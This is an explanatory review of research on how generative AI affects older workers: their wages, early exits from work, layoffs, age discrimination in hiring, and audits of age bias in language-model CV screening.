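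In exposed occupations, the wage value of an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people with 3 years' experience, did not change significantly for those with 15, and fell by 0.12 points for those with 25, all relative to less exposed occupations. (A point is a hundredth of a log, or about 1%.) On the fitted curve, the change turns negative at about 18 years of experience.

The pay advantage of a worker with twenty-five years' experience over a beginner has still grown, because it includes the larger gains from the early years. The table adds up these yearly changes, and its last column combines them with another estimate from the study, that a graduate with fifteen years' experience in an exposed occupation earned 3.2 points less than if pay there had kept pace with pay in less exposed work.

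| Years of experience | Change in the value of one more year | Change in advantage over a new entrant | Change in a graduate's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31 | – | −5.9 |
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.9 | −5.1 |
| 15 | +0.05 | +2.7 | −3.2 |
| 25 | −0.12 | +2.4 | −3.5 |
| 40 | −0.38 | −1.3 | −7.3 |

By these figures, mid-career graduates lost less than beginners, and graduates near retirement lost the most. But the top and bottom rows depend heavily on the shape of the curve. More flexible curves also show a gain early in a career and a loss late in it, but the loss starts later.

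Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain the pattern with two opposing forces. AI makes codified knowledge easier to get, which raises the value of the practical knowledge that complements it, but AI also makes some old routines obsolete. Suppose the first force adds 0.05 points to pay for every 1% a worker adds to their practical knowledge, and the second subtracts 0.2 points for each year of experience. Someone early in their career who adds 10% a year gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points from another year, while a veteran who adds only 1% loses 0.15. Their explanation combines the grey-beard claim with Deming and Noray's account of obsolescence, though the pay data can't separate the two forces.

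The study also can't separate experience from age, because it calculates experience as age minus years of schooling minus six. It assigns 25 years of experience to every 47-year-old with a four-year degree, including someone who recently changed careers. The late-career loss might therefore reflect how employers treat older people rather than what they know.

There are other reasons for caution. The return to late-career experience may already have been changing before ChatGPT (a test for a pre-trend gave p = 0.06). The early-career gain is much weaker when exposure is measured with the score from *GPTs are GPTs*, although the late-career loss remains. If companies now keep only their best young workers, pay will rise faster over the first few years of experience even if the value of experience hasn't changed.

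### Starting pay by rank and age

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) examines rank separately from age. It compares starting pay for new positions across occupations within the same company, in American knowledge industries such as information and finance. By 2026, moving from low to high AI exposure (the 10th to the 90th percentile) was associated with 7.5% lower starting pay in junior positions and 3.2% lower starting pay in mid-level ones. For senior positions, the estimated difference was 1.8% lower pay, which was not statistically significant.

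If these estimates are right, the gap between senior and junior starting pay widened by about 6% because junior pay fell. An earlier version of the research, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared more exposed companies with less exposed ones and found that senior starting pay was stable or rising. The later version, which used newer data and a different method, did not find a rise.

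Starting pay in junior positions fell in every age group, and the largest estimated fall was among people over 40. In mid-level positions, the decline was concentrated among people under 40. A 55-year-old who has to start again in a junior position in an exposed occupation may therefore face the same decline in starting pay as a graduate, or a larger one.

Most of these pay figures are estimates, however. The data supplier, Revelio, predicts starting pay from details such as the employer, job title, location and seniority. The result for older juniors may therefore reflect the jobs they took more than their individual pay. Pay in job advertisements, which Revelio doesn't have to predict, also fell by 8.7% between low and high exposure. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such relationship in the actual starting salaries of young recruits. The two results are hard to reconcile, though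 the studies cover different industries and employers, which may partly explain the difference.

The fall in Azar and colleagues' data does not seem to come from a change in who was hired, because adjusting for recruits' sex, race, education and experience reduced it only slightly. They also found a 4.9% decline in official figures for median hourly pay in 2025. Losing junior workers would normally raise the median, so it can't have caused this decline.

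Weaker bargaining power is a more likely explanation. An experienced accountant whose work has become more valuable may still not get a raise if no other company is offering her a job. The rate of direct moves from one job to another fell by 2.8 percentage points in highly exposed work, more than a quarter of its earlier level, and people at every rank and age became less likely to leave their employer. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, also report that job switching has fallen more among workers highly exposed to AI.

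### The falling college premium

If AI makes book learning easily available, formal education should lose some of its value in the labour market. The pay advantage of American graduates has indeed fallen. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reproduces the abstract of another study by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, which puts the premium at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026. If these figures are in logs, as is usual, graduates earned 87% more than other workers in 2022 and 78% more in 2026.

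The study links about 28% of the fall to AI exposure but describes the link as noncausal. Even if AI caused that part, something else caused the rest. The blog's author doubts that AI is driving the change at all. Demand for graduates had also weakened long before ChatGPT. According to *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025), the premium rose substantially in the 1980s and 1990s, then stagnated because demand for graduates slowed relative to demand for people with a high-school education.

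Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a similar decline within exposed occupations, where the return to a year of schooling fell from 7.5 to 6.9 points. Both studies use the same household survey, so their evidence is not fully independent. The result also depends on how researchers treat the highest earners, whose exact pay the Census Bureau withholds. In 2023 the bureau began replacing a fixed cap on recorded pay with the average for top earners, which raised the recorded pay of many graduates in exposed jobs. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the new values without adjusting for this change, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 points to 0.09, but the changes in the return to experience remained. Absawy, whom they cite, used the same survey and found that the education premium had risen.

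## Early exits among workers over 55, from the personal computer to AI

Wage data leave out people who have stopped working. If a 58-year-old accountant loses her job and never finds another, the average pay of experienced accountants no longer includes her and can stay as high as before. Economists have studied how often this happened when offices adopted computers, and one has looked for the same pattern since ChatGPT came out.

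### Expected and unexpected change

Bartel and Sicherman (1999) explain in *Technological Change and the Labor Market* why new technology can lengthen a career or cut it short. Where methods change all the time, employers may train people more, and workers who have trained have a reason to stay and use what they learned. But new methods also make old skills obsolete, which lowers what a worker can earn by staying. People can plan for steady change. If it suddenly speeds up, a 62-year-old who planned to work three more years has to decide whether retraining is worthwhile.

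Bartel and Sicherman combined surveys of older American men from 1966 to 1983 with the rate of technological change in each man's industry, using productivity growth as a proxy. Men in industries with faster average change retired later. When change sped up unexpectedly, men retired earlier, especially at 65 and over. Men who disliked learning may have avoided fast-changing industries, so the later retirements there don't show that steady change would keep everyone working longer.

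People now over 55 chose their occupations decades before ChatGPT, so for them AI is an unexpected change. If unexpected change leads people to retire early, more of them should be leaving work now. Someone who starts work today expecting AI to keep changing the job might retire later than they do.

### When the personal computer arrived

Friedberg (2003), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, attributes older workers' lower computer use to approaching retirement, not to age alone. Bick explains the age gap in AI use the same way. Computer users also retired later. In a 1999 version of the research, Friedberg reported that non-users were 25% more likely than users to leave work between 1992 and 1996.

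Retirement plans could instead affect computer use, because someone who plans to retire next year has little reason to learn to use a spreadsheet. Friedberg therefore predicted each older worker's computer use from that of younger workers in the same type of job, whose habits should not depend on the older worker's retirement plans. In an early draft, Friedberg estimated that using a computer lowered the probability of retiring by 30%. Friedberg called the results inconclusive in the 1999 version, but again found signs of a direct effect in 2001. Jobs in which many people use computers may also be easier to keep at 62 for other reasons, and adjusting for job characteristics may not account for all of them.

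In Italy, Biagi, Cavapozzi and Miniaci (2007), in *Technology, Skills and Retirement*, also found that better-educated men with computer skills retired later.

Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, used millions of survey responses from 1984 to 2017 to measure what happened when older workers fell behind in computer use. Their "knowledge gap" is roughly the difference in computer use between workers in their forties and older workers in the same occupation. For example, if 70% of secretaries in their forties used word processors and 60% of those over 50 did, the gap would be 10 percentage points (NBER, *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers*, 2021). Hudomiet and Willis tested whether more older workers left an occupation in the years when its gap was large. They also compared older workers with younger ones in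 the same occupation and year, so that a general decline in the occupation would not distort the result.

An average of 8% of workers aged 50 to 69 left the labour force each year, and a gap of 10 points raised that share by 1 to 1.4 points. At 8% a year, 43 of every 100 workers would remain after ten years, compared with 38 at 9.2%. In practice the gap shrank and had largely closed by the mid-2010s. Older workers had learned to use computers, though some who never learned had presumably retired by then.

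The gap had almost no effect on unemployment. Older workers who lacked computer skills mostly stopped working instead of looking for another job, and some moved from full-time to part-time work. A 10-point gap was also associated with a fall of 6% to 7% in annual earnings, partly because people worked less. Among those who worked all year, the more reliable estimate of the fall was about 2.5%. The effects were largest for women, office workers, people with some college education but no degree, and people aged 60 to 64.

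Computer programmers had no knowledge gap because they all already used computers in the 1980s. How much a technology affects an occupation is therefore a poor predictor of whether older workers in that occupation will fall behind.

In the surveys described earlier, the gap in AI use between late-career and mid-career workers is about twelve points. If this gap had the same effect as the computer gap, it would push an extra 1.2% to 1.7% of older workers out of the labour force each year. That estimate is probably too high, because a chatbot is much easier to learn than a computer was. Hudomiet and Willis point out that many men born in the 1930s had to learn to type before they could get much out of a computer.

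Older workers can lose income even when a technology increases demand for their occupation. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate technologies that save labour from those that augment it. Labour-saving technologies reduced exposed workers' earnings at every age. When technologies augmented labour, employers spent more in total on pay in the affected occupations, mainly because they employed more people. New entrants earned more, but people already in the job earned less, and the loss fell mainly on older, white-collar and higher-paid workers.

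This casts some doubt on the grey-beard claim, which tends to assume that a technology that complements an occupation will also benefit its experienced workers. Many of these workers were experts in an older way of doing the work. The effect of AI could be different if the judgement people acquired before AI is still useful when they work with it, as Beck and Yegge expect.

### The Boston College study

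*Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) examines whether Americans aged 55 and over have been leaving AI-exposed jobs more often since ChatGPT was released. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Each household takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more, so Sanzenbacher could see whether someone who had a job in one month was still working a year later.

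The study has 102,097 observations of people first seen working between January 2014 and April 2025. Sanzenbacher left out those whose second interview fell between March 2020 and December 2021, when the pandemic affected who kept working. He also left out anyone first seen in the year before ChatGPT's release, because the twelve months between their interviews spanned the release.

The exposure score comes from Tufts University and runs from 0 to 100. It combines the scores by Eloundou and colleagues and by Felten and colleagues with a measure of how well an occupation's tasks suit machine learning. Web and digital interface designers score 100, and operators of excavating machines in mines score 0.

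Sanzenbacher estimated the relationship between exposure and leaving work before ChatGPT's release and how that relationship changed afterwards, adjusting for age, education, pay and other characteristics. The table shows the percentage-point difference associated with one standard deviation (18 points) more exposure. The last row is part of the row above it.

| Situation a year later | Before ChatGPT | Change since ChatGPT |
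|---|---|---|
| Not working, for any reason | −0.55 | +0.50 |
| Unemployed and looking for work | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Neither working nor looking | −0.54 | +0.28 |
| Retired | +0.11 | +0.02 |

Before ChatGPT, older workers in jobs more exposed to AI were less likely to stop working than otherwise similar people. That advantage has almost disappeared. The increases in total exits and unemployment are statistically significant, but the increase in people neither working nor looking for work is not. The estimated change in retirement is close to zero, with a plausible range of about 0.4 points in either direction.

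Computers pushed older workers out of the labour force without raising their unemployment. Since ChatGPT's release, the clearest increase has been in older people who want a job but can't find one. This looks more like job loss than workers leaving because they are reluctant to learn the new technology.

Sanzenbacher illustrated the results by predicting the share of older workers in each of six occupations who would stop working within a year.

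| Occupation, from least to most exposed | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% | 1% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% | 4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% | 9% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% | 16% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% | 22% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% | 28% |

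The programmers still have the lowest exit rate of the six and the aides the highest. Workers more exposed to AI tend to have better pay, more education and less physical work, all of which help people stay in a job into their sixties. AI exposure may have narrowed the gap in exit rates, but it has not reversed it.

These figures are predictions based on each occupation's exposure score, not counts of programmers or painters who left. The model applies the same relationship between exposure and exits to every occupation, so the estimate for programmers depends partly on what happened to accountants and clerks. That estimate is also imprecise. If the uncertainty in the main result carries over in proportion, the increase for programmers could be between about 0.3 and 4.5 points.

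The predictions show only the part of the change associated with exposure to AI. Suppose the exit rate in jobs that AI can't do had fallen by two points since 2022 because higher living costs left people unable to afford retirement. If programmers felt the same pressure, their actual exit rate would have risen by only 0.4 points, which is the 2.4-point rise the model associates with exposure minus the two-point fall.

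AI may not have caused the whole increase. The comparison period is mostly before the pandemic, so anything that has hurt exposed occupations since then can look like an effect of ChatGPT. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut staff. Sanzenbacher mentions cuts to US government research spending as another possible cause. He also notes that hiring by AI start-ups may be hiding some of the damage, so exits could rise further when that hiring stops growing.

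The study covers only people aged 55 and over, so it can't show whether AI has affected them more than 35-year-olds. It also doesn't measure experience.

### Why payroll data show no gap

This result and the ADP payroll records can both be true, even though the records show that employment of people over 50 grew almost as fast in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Sanzenbacher measured how many people stop working, while payroll records count jobholders, whose number also depends on how many people join the group.

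Sanzenbacher finds that each additional point of exposure is associated with an increase of 0.029 percentage points in the yearly exit rate since ChatGPT. The increase would therefore be about 1.7 percentage points larger for a job with a score of 80 than for one with a score of 20. Suppose an exposed occupation has 100 older workers, and each year 12 leave and 12 others arrive. If the exit rate rises from 12% to 13.7% and arrivals stay the same, the occupation would have about 95 older workers after three and a half years.

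A 5% loss is within the margin of error of the payroll estimate for workers aged 50 and over, so the two studies are compatible. Based on the payroll figures, though, the true loss may be smaller than Sanzenbacher's central estimate implies.

The household survey also includes people who lost a job because their employer closed, while the payroll sample leaves them out. If closures have become more common in exposed industries, the payroll data understate the losses.

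The different age limits could also matter. The payroll group starts at 50 and the Boston College sample at 55, which is a large difference this close to retirement. For example, if a third of the payroll group were aged 50 to 54, a 4% rise in their employment would cancel out a 2% fall among the older two-thirds.

A third difference is how the studies treat people who change jobs or cut their hours. If a 57-year-old programmer loses a job and becomes a full-time bus driver, the payroll data show one fewer worker in an exposed occupation, while Sanzenbacher counts the same person as still working. Someone who cuts back from five days a week to two also drops out of the payroll sample, which covers only full-time workers, but still counts as employed in the household survey. The Boston College study can therefore miss people who stay in work on much worse terms.

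It can also miss short spells of unemployment, since a person who loses a job in March and finds another by October looks the same a year later as someone who never lost one. The survey does not follow people who move house, and Hudomiet and Willis, who linked records from the same survey, could follow only 69% of workers for a year. They note that people who lose their jobs are more likely to move, which would understate job loss, although they expect this bias to be small among people over 50.

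The exposure scores also differ. The payroll comparison for workers over 50 sorted occupations into five groups by the score of Eloundou and colleagues, whereas Sanzenbacher used the combined score and assumed that exits rise smoothly with it. An occupation can rank differently on the two scores. Applying the same score and age groups to both data sources would be the simplest way to settle the matter.

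### Retiring instead of learning AI

Sanzenbacher began the study after reading a Wall Street Journal article about workers who chose to retire instead of taking on AI. In *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, Sanzenbacher says that reports of technology layoffs hitting older workers also prompted it. In Newswav's *Older workers are retiring instead of having to learn AI*, a worker explains the decision to retire by saying, "I'll let the younger guys do this."

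Sanzenbacher told AARP that some people are leaving because they don't want to learn an entirely new technology. The study provides little support for this, since it found no measurable increase in retirement and the interviews don't record whether people left because of AI.

Some people no doubt retire because of AI. But so many Americans retire every year that reporters can find people who mention AI even if the total number of retirements hasn't changed. A compulsory course on a new tool might lead someone already thinking of retiring to leave only a few months earlier.

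The survey may also record some early retirements as unemployment. A programmer who loses her job at 61, for example, might look for work for eight months, then give up and call herself retired. If her second interview comes during the search, the survey counts her as unemployed. Sanzenbacher cites earlier research by Munnell, Rutledge and himself showing that losing a job often leads to early retirement, so some of the extra unemployment could turn into retirement later.

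Newswav also reports that the share of Americans over 55 who were in the labour force fell from 40.3% to 38.5% in early 2020, stayed between 38% and 39% afterwards, and had fallen further by March 2026. This is weak evidence about AI because the large generation born after the Second World War is now between its early sixties and eighty. The average person over 55 is therefore getting older, which lowers the share even if nobody retires earlier than planned.

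Training could keep some people in work if reluctance to learn is part of the problem. The Urban Institute makes this case in "AI and Older Workers", a report commissioned by AARP. According to BenefitsPRO's *Older workers urged to embrace AI to extend their careers* (2026), the report recommends that people over 50 use AI to learn and become more productive while continuing to promote the value of their own expertise. It also advises employers to give older workers paid time to practise, which addresses Bick's point about short horizons because the employer then bears the cost of learning.

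AARP's *Guiding AI Forward* warns that stereotypes may lead employers to leave older workers out of AI training, and says these workers have the skills most essential for using AI well. Hailey D'Elia, who co-wrote the Urban Institute report, told AARP that young people take AI's answers to older colleagues who know the subject. The evidence here for this grey-beard claim comes from interviews with business leaders, AI experts and others. Interviews can show that such checking happens, but not how often or whether employers pay for it.

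Such partnerships helped some older people when computers arrived. Hudomiet told AARP that older professors who knew which research questions mattered but couldn't use computers teamed up with students who could. But a tenured professor has time to find such a student, and the office workers hurt most by the knowledge gap had less choice about whether to use a computer.

AARP describes a scenario by economists at several American institutions in which AI extends careers over the next 25 years by making remote work easier. In the short term, however, the same economists expect a "significant" increase in older workers leaving the labour force.

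### Layoffs and finding another job

Unemployment insurance claims help separate layoffs from retirements, because people can claim only if they lost a job through no fault of their own. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the AI exposure of each person's last occupation. It finds no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. The most exposed group made 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19, but the difference was not statistically significant.

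Claims did rise among graduates in exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. People with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed jobs made about 13,000 claims a month when ChatGPT came out, more than 22,000 in July 2023 and about 16,000 in May 2026. The peak came eight months after ChatGPT's release, which is early for AI to have replaced so many people. Hyman and colleagues think the end of the pandemic boom probably explains much of the first rise, but explains less well why claims were still high in 2026.

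Older workers did not fare worse than younger ones in these data. Hyman and colleagues divided claimants into four age groups, from 25–35 to 56–65, and found that claims from highly exposed occupations rose by similar proportions in all four. If AI-related layoffs were concentrated among highly paid, experienced workers, the oldest group's claims should have risen more than the others'.

The method was tested on six large employers that had announced AI-related layoffs. Unemployment claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly from people in occupations exposed to AI, and an estimated 58% of those affected filed within ten weeks. Many job losses never appear as claims, because people who find work quickly often don't file and the self-employed usually can't. Claims also miss anyone who goes straight into retirement.

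Unemployment can rise among older workers even if layoffs don't. Suppose 4% of the people in an occupation lose their jobs each year, and each takes three months to find another. At any time, 1% are unemployed. If companies hire less and the search takes six months, 2% are unemployed, even though no more people have lost their jobs or filed a first claim for unemployment benefits. Slower hiring could explain why Sanzenbacher found more unemployment among exposed older workers while Californian claims barely changed. It would also fit the ADP records, in which hiring has fallen at every age.

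A long job search is expensive. California's unemployment benefits replace up to half of a worker's previous earnings, capped at $450 a week, for no more than 26 weeks. In the Boston College sample, older workers in the more exposed half of jobs earned an average of $1,410 a week. Someone on that pay would receive less than a third of it in benefits.

Older workers also tend to take larger pay cuts than younger workers when they find another job. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* examines Americans who lost their jobs to technological change in the 1990s and attributes older workers' large losses to knowledge that was useful only to their employer. A company shares the returns from such knowledge with long-serving staff by paying them more. If new technology makes the knowledge obsolete, those staff cost more than they produce, and the company dismisses them. No other employer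 will then match their old salary.

For example, a 35-year-old might earn $80,000, including $5,000 for knowledge specific to the company, while a 58-year-old colleague earns $110,000, including $35,000 for such knowledge. If both lose their jobs and find others that pay $75,000 for their general skills, the younger worker takes a 6% pay cut and the older one a 32% cut. If the older worker also spends a year looking for work and had planned to work until 65, the total loss is $320,000, or 42% of the pay expected over those seven years.

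This mechanism depends on tenure more than age. A 40-year-old who has spent eighteen years at one firm may have much more company-specific pay to lose than a 58-year-old who joined last year. The loss should also be smaller for someone whose expertise is useful to many employers, such as an engineer who can judge the design of almost any software.

Older people are also less likely to move to a different industry or occupation, according to *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025), a study from the Pension Research Council at the University of Pennsylvania. AARP, summarizing the study, says that many older workers could benefit from AI but are more vulnerable to rapid disruption. If accounting jobs disappear, a 60-year-old accountant is more likely than a 30-year-old to compete for the ones that remain instead of retraining.

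Researchers don't yet know how large these losses are for people who lose AI-exposed jobs. In its *AI and the Future of Work* project, the California Policy Lab plans to compare claimants from highly exposed occupations with similar people from less exposed ones, and to measure whether they find jobs with comparable pay. Separate results by age would show whether long experience helps people recover from a layoff, or whether employers pass over older applicants despite their experience.

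## Hiring experiments and audits of age bias

Employers who reject an older applicant rarely give age as the reason. Hiring records can't show whether it was, because a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old usually differ in much more than age. Economists therefore run correspondence studies. They invent applicants, send employers matched applications that differ only in the trait under study, and count how many of each kind receive a callback, such as an invitation to interview. If the older applicants hear back less often, employers are probably reacting to their age.

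### Callbacks by age

*Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2015; final version 2019) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 applications for American jobs in administration, retail sales, cleaning and security. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Among women applying for administrative jobs, about 14% of the youngest group received a callback, compared with fewer than 8% of the oldest. In retail sales, the callback rate fell from about 29% for the youngest women to 18% for the oldest, and from about 21% to 15% for men.

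Researchers disagree about how much experience the fictitious 65-year-old should have. If the applicant has the same few years as the 30-year-old, the applications match, but an employer may wonder what the older person did for the other three decades, which could exaggerate discrimination. If experience rises with age, the application looks realistic, but employers who value experience may call back older applicants despite a bias against their age, which can hide that bias. Suppose being 65 lowers the callback rate by 8 points and thirty more years of experience raise it by 5. A study that holds experience constant would find a gap of 8 points, which is the penalty for age itself. A study that lets experience rise would find a gap of 3 points, which describes the prospects of a typical older applicant.

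Neumark and colleagues gave some fictitious older applicants short work histories and others histories as long as their ages implied. Some applicants had moved to a less demanding job late in their careers, as many real workers do. They found robust evidence of discrimination against older women, especially those near retirement age.

It was considerably weaker for men once the researchers corrected for another possible bias. Employers may think that older applicants vary more than younger ones in ways a CV doesn't show. Even if employers think both groups are equally able on average, this can raise or lower older applicants' callbacks, depending on how good an applicant has to be to get one.

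The experiment took place before generative AI, and it included no jobs in which employers expect thirty years of practice to produce rare judgement. A 60-year-old software architect might do better than an administrative assistant of the same age.

### Interviews and age limits

A callback is only the first stage of hiring. CEPAR's *Strong evidence employers discriminate on age at in-person interviews* summarises a 2020 paper in which Neumark compared two hiring procedures. When employers saw applicants' ages from the start, they made far fewer job offers to older people. When they chose whom to interview from online applications that concealed age, older applicants were not disadvantaged in getting interviews but were less likely to get an offer afterwards. Hiding age on the application therefore seems to have postponed the rejection. Interviewers may also have learned something relevant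 in person that the form didn't ask about, a possibility that is harder to rule out here than in an experiment with invented applicants.

In *Prime Years, Hidden Bias*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 14 million applications on a large job platform in China to compare applicants only one year apart in age, who should have nearly the same skills. The chance of getting hired fell after 30, most sharply between 35 and 50, and the decline began earlier for women. A 38-year-old may have 25 years of work left, so employers can't be rejecting applicants of that age mainly because they will soon retire, a reason employers often give for preferring younger people.

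These figures leave out people who never applied. Chinese employers often state an age limit in job advertisements. RFBerlin's *Too Old to Apply for a Job?* reports that these limits are systematically linked to who applies and what skills they have. Many other countries forbid explicit limits, but the wording of an advertisement can have a similar effect. *Navigating the golden years* (Aitken, 2025), a chapter of the OECD's 2025 Employment Outlook, cites research by Burn and colleagues on advertisements whose wording implies that older people lack technological skill, health or the right personality. Such wording discourages older people from applying, and employers who use it are also more likely to discriminate when they hire.

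### AI skills on an older applicant's CV

If employers reject older applicants because they expect them to struggle with new technology, evidence of AI skills should help. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) tested this with 1,725 people who had made hiring decisions, mostly in Britain and the United States. In August and September 2025, each looked at 10 to 15 pairs of fictitious CVs and chose one candidate from each pair to invite to interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer.

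In some pairs, one candidate was about 60 and the other about 32. The older candidate's CV sometimes listed AI skills, with or without a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company, while the younger candidate's never did. When neither candidate had AI skills, recruiters chose the older one about 38% of the time for software engineers, 35% for office assistants and 30% for graphic designers, compared with the 50% expected if age made no difference.

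Stephany and colleagues report the effect of AI skills as a change in log-odds. For an older office assistant, a company certificate adds 0.76, which multiplies the odds of an invitation by e^0.76, or 2.14. A 35% chance means odds of 35 to 65, or 0.54. Multiplying by 2.14 gives 1.15, which is a chance of about 54%. The last three columns of the table are approximate because they use the same calculation for the other cases.

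| Job | Older candidate without AI skills | AI skills, no certificate | University certificate | Company certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 38% | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Office assistant | 35% | 47% | 51% | 54% |
| Graphic designer | 30% | 40% | 40% | 41% |

Stephany and colleagues themselves report somewhat lower figures for older software engineers with certificates, 44% to 50% in one place and 50% to 55% in another. By any of these figures, AI skills removed most or all of the disadvantage for software engineers and office assistants, and about half of it for graphic designers. About 44% of recruiters for design jobs wrote negatively about AI skills, roughly twice the share among recruiters for software jobs.

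The older candidate matched the younger one only because the younger one had no AI skills. If both listed them and recruiters valued them equally, the older office assistant would be back at 35%. Listing AI skills without a certificate is easy, so younger applicants can do the same. The advantage could therefore shrink quickly, and may already have shrunk for some jobs since 2025. If younger applicants do list AI skills, an older applicant who doesn't would be worse off than before.

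Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly favoured candidates with AI skills much more strongly than recruiters who rarely used it. The same certificate may therefore help an older applicant at one company but do little at another.

The experiment provides little evidence about the value of long experience, because the researchers gave older and younger candidates a similar number of years in relevant jobs. For office assistants, the younger candidates had three to five years. A 60-year-old with so little relevant experience looks more like a career changer than a veteran, and recruiters might treat someone with thirty years in the job differently. Recruiters also knew they weren't hiring anyone, though having to choose between two CVs made it harder to give only socially acceptable answers. The study had no comparison from before generative AI, so it can't show whether AI has increased the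 age penalty.

### What hiring managers believe

Hiring managers say they are more likely to consider younger people for work with AI. YouGov surveyed 1,488 people involved in hiring in the United States and four European countries for *Age-Proofing AI* (2024), a report from Generation, a non-profit that trains people for jobs. For roles that regularly use AI tools, 90% of the American managers said they would probably consider candidates under 35, and 32% said the same about candidates over 60. The European figures were 86% and 33%, for slightly different age groups.

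Generation says that the preference for younger people is stronger for AI roles than for others. Its 2023 survey found that 47% of managers would hire someone aged 30 to 44, while only 13% would hire someone aged 55 or over. But managers may consider many people they would not hire, so comparing the two surveys can't show how much AI adds to the preference. The later survey also took place in spring 2024, when far fewer managers had worked with AI agents.

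The same managers who preferred younger applicants were satisfied with the older people they had hired. In the earlier survey, 89% said that their employees over 45 performed at least as well as younger colleagues. Generation takes this as evidence that the stereotypes are wrong. They may be, but the managers were rating only people who had passed selection. If a company hires one in ten of its younger applicants and only the best one in thirty of its older ones, the older recruits should do better on average, even if the two groups of applicants were equally good. The result would then reflect the company's higher bar for older applicants, not how good they are in general.

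The belief that older workers are behind with technology has some basis in averages. In *Staying in the game*, another chapter of the OECD's Employment Outlook, Zakrzewska (2025) reports that older workers use specialised software less than younger people in the same occupation, by 5% in Norway and 37% in Korea. Such a large difference between countries suggests that age itself is not the main cause and that schooling, training or how companies assign work matters a great deal. Employers can also learn little from an average about a particular applicant, who may have used the software for years.

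Participation in training also declines with age. In 2023, a third of people aged 60 to 65 had taken part in training, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 44. Across 23 European countries, an average of 32% of people aged 55 to 65 take courses that don't lead to a formal qualification, compared with 49% of those aged 25 to 54, according to OECD figures cited by Euronews (2025). According to Zakrzewska, 45% of workers aged 60 to 65 learn by doing, compared with 62% of those aged 25 to 29.

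Employers who expect older workers to lack AI skills may be partly causing the gap. If a company sends its 30-year-olds on an AI course and leaves out its 57-year-olds, the 57-year-olds will end up knowing less about AI. Some older workers also turn training down, and the OECD figures don't separate them from those who weren't offered it. Aitken adds that some people come to believe the stereotypes about their own age and stop applying for courses or promotions.

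Generation reports that 48% of midcareer and older people who had changed jobs had trained in the previous three years, compared with 34% of those who were unemployed. But motivated people are more likely both to train and to find work, so the difference may overstate the effect of training.

### How language models treat older applicants

Many companies now use software to rank applications before a person reads them. This could reduce age bias if the software applied the same standard to everyone, but it could also spread a single bias across many companies. If 100 companies have the same vacancy and the recruiters at 40 of them won't consider anyone over 55, an older applicant still has a chance at the other 60. If all 100 use one model that ranks older people low, the applicant may have no chance at any of them.

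Language models can favour some older people by associating age with competence. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although US Census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. They then had ChatGPT write CVs for 54 occupations using 16 female and 16 male names, and score each CV from 1 to 100. ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 CVs for each sex, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. It made the women younger and less experienced, and then gave their CVs lower scores. According to Walsh's account for the University of California, the age difference averaged 1.6 years and ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified.

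This result for older men is the reverse of what most hiring experiments with human recruiters have found. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT favors applicants for their age alone, because the older applicants it invented usually had more experience too. Correspondence studies that let experience rise with age have the same problem. The clearest bias is in the CVs ChatGPT wrote, which gave women shorter careers solely because of their names. A 58-year-old woman who asks a chatbot to draft her CV may therefore want to check that it hasn't left out part of her career.

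*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten language models how far they agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and then how far they agreed with the opposite statement. Nine of the ten leaned towards older workers. The effects were generally small, and the result was the weakest of any topic tested.

Mistral Large, for example, averaged −0.29 on a scale where negative numbers favour older workers, scoring −0.89 on the first statement and +0.31 on the second. Its lean towards older workers apparently came from rejecting both statements, but more firmly rejecting the one that favoured younger workers. A model trained to avoid offensive generalisations might well answer this way and still rank an older applicant's CV lower.

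Audits with actual CVs have concentrated on race and sex. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the correspondence study to 14 language models released over three years, giving each 24,024 pairs of applications. Racial bias reversed direction between earlier and later generations of models. If age bias is equally changeable, a test of ChatGPT from a year or two ago is weak evidence about the model a company uses now, and employers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed models. Gao and colleagues also mention the class action against the screening company Workday, which includes claims by older workers.

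The order in which an audit presents CVs can bias its results. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that researchers may mistake a model's tendency to pick CVs by position for a preference between candidates. If a model picks the first CV 60% of the time, whatever the CVs contain, an auditor would find a 20-point advantage for older applicants when their CVs always come first and a 20-point penalty when they always come second. Showing each pair in both orders removes this error.

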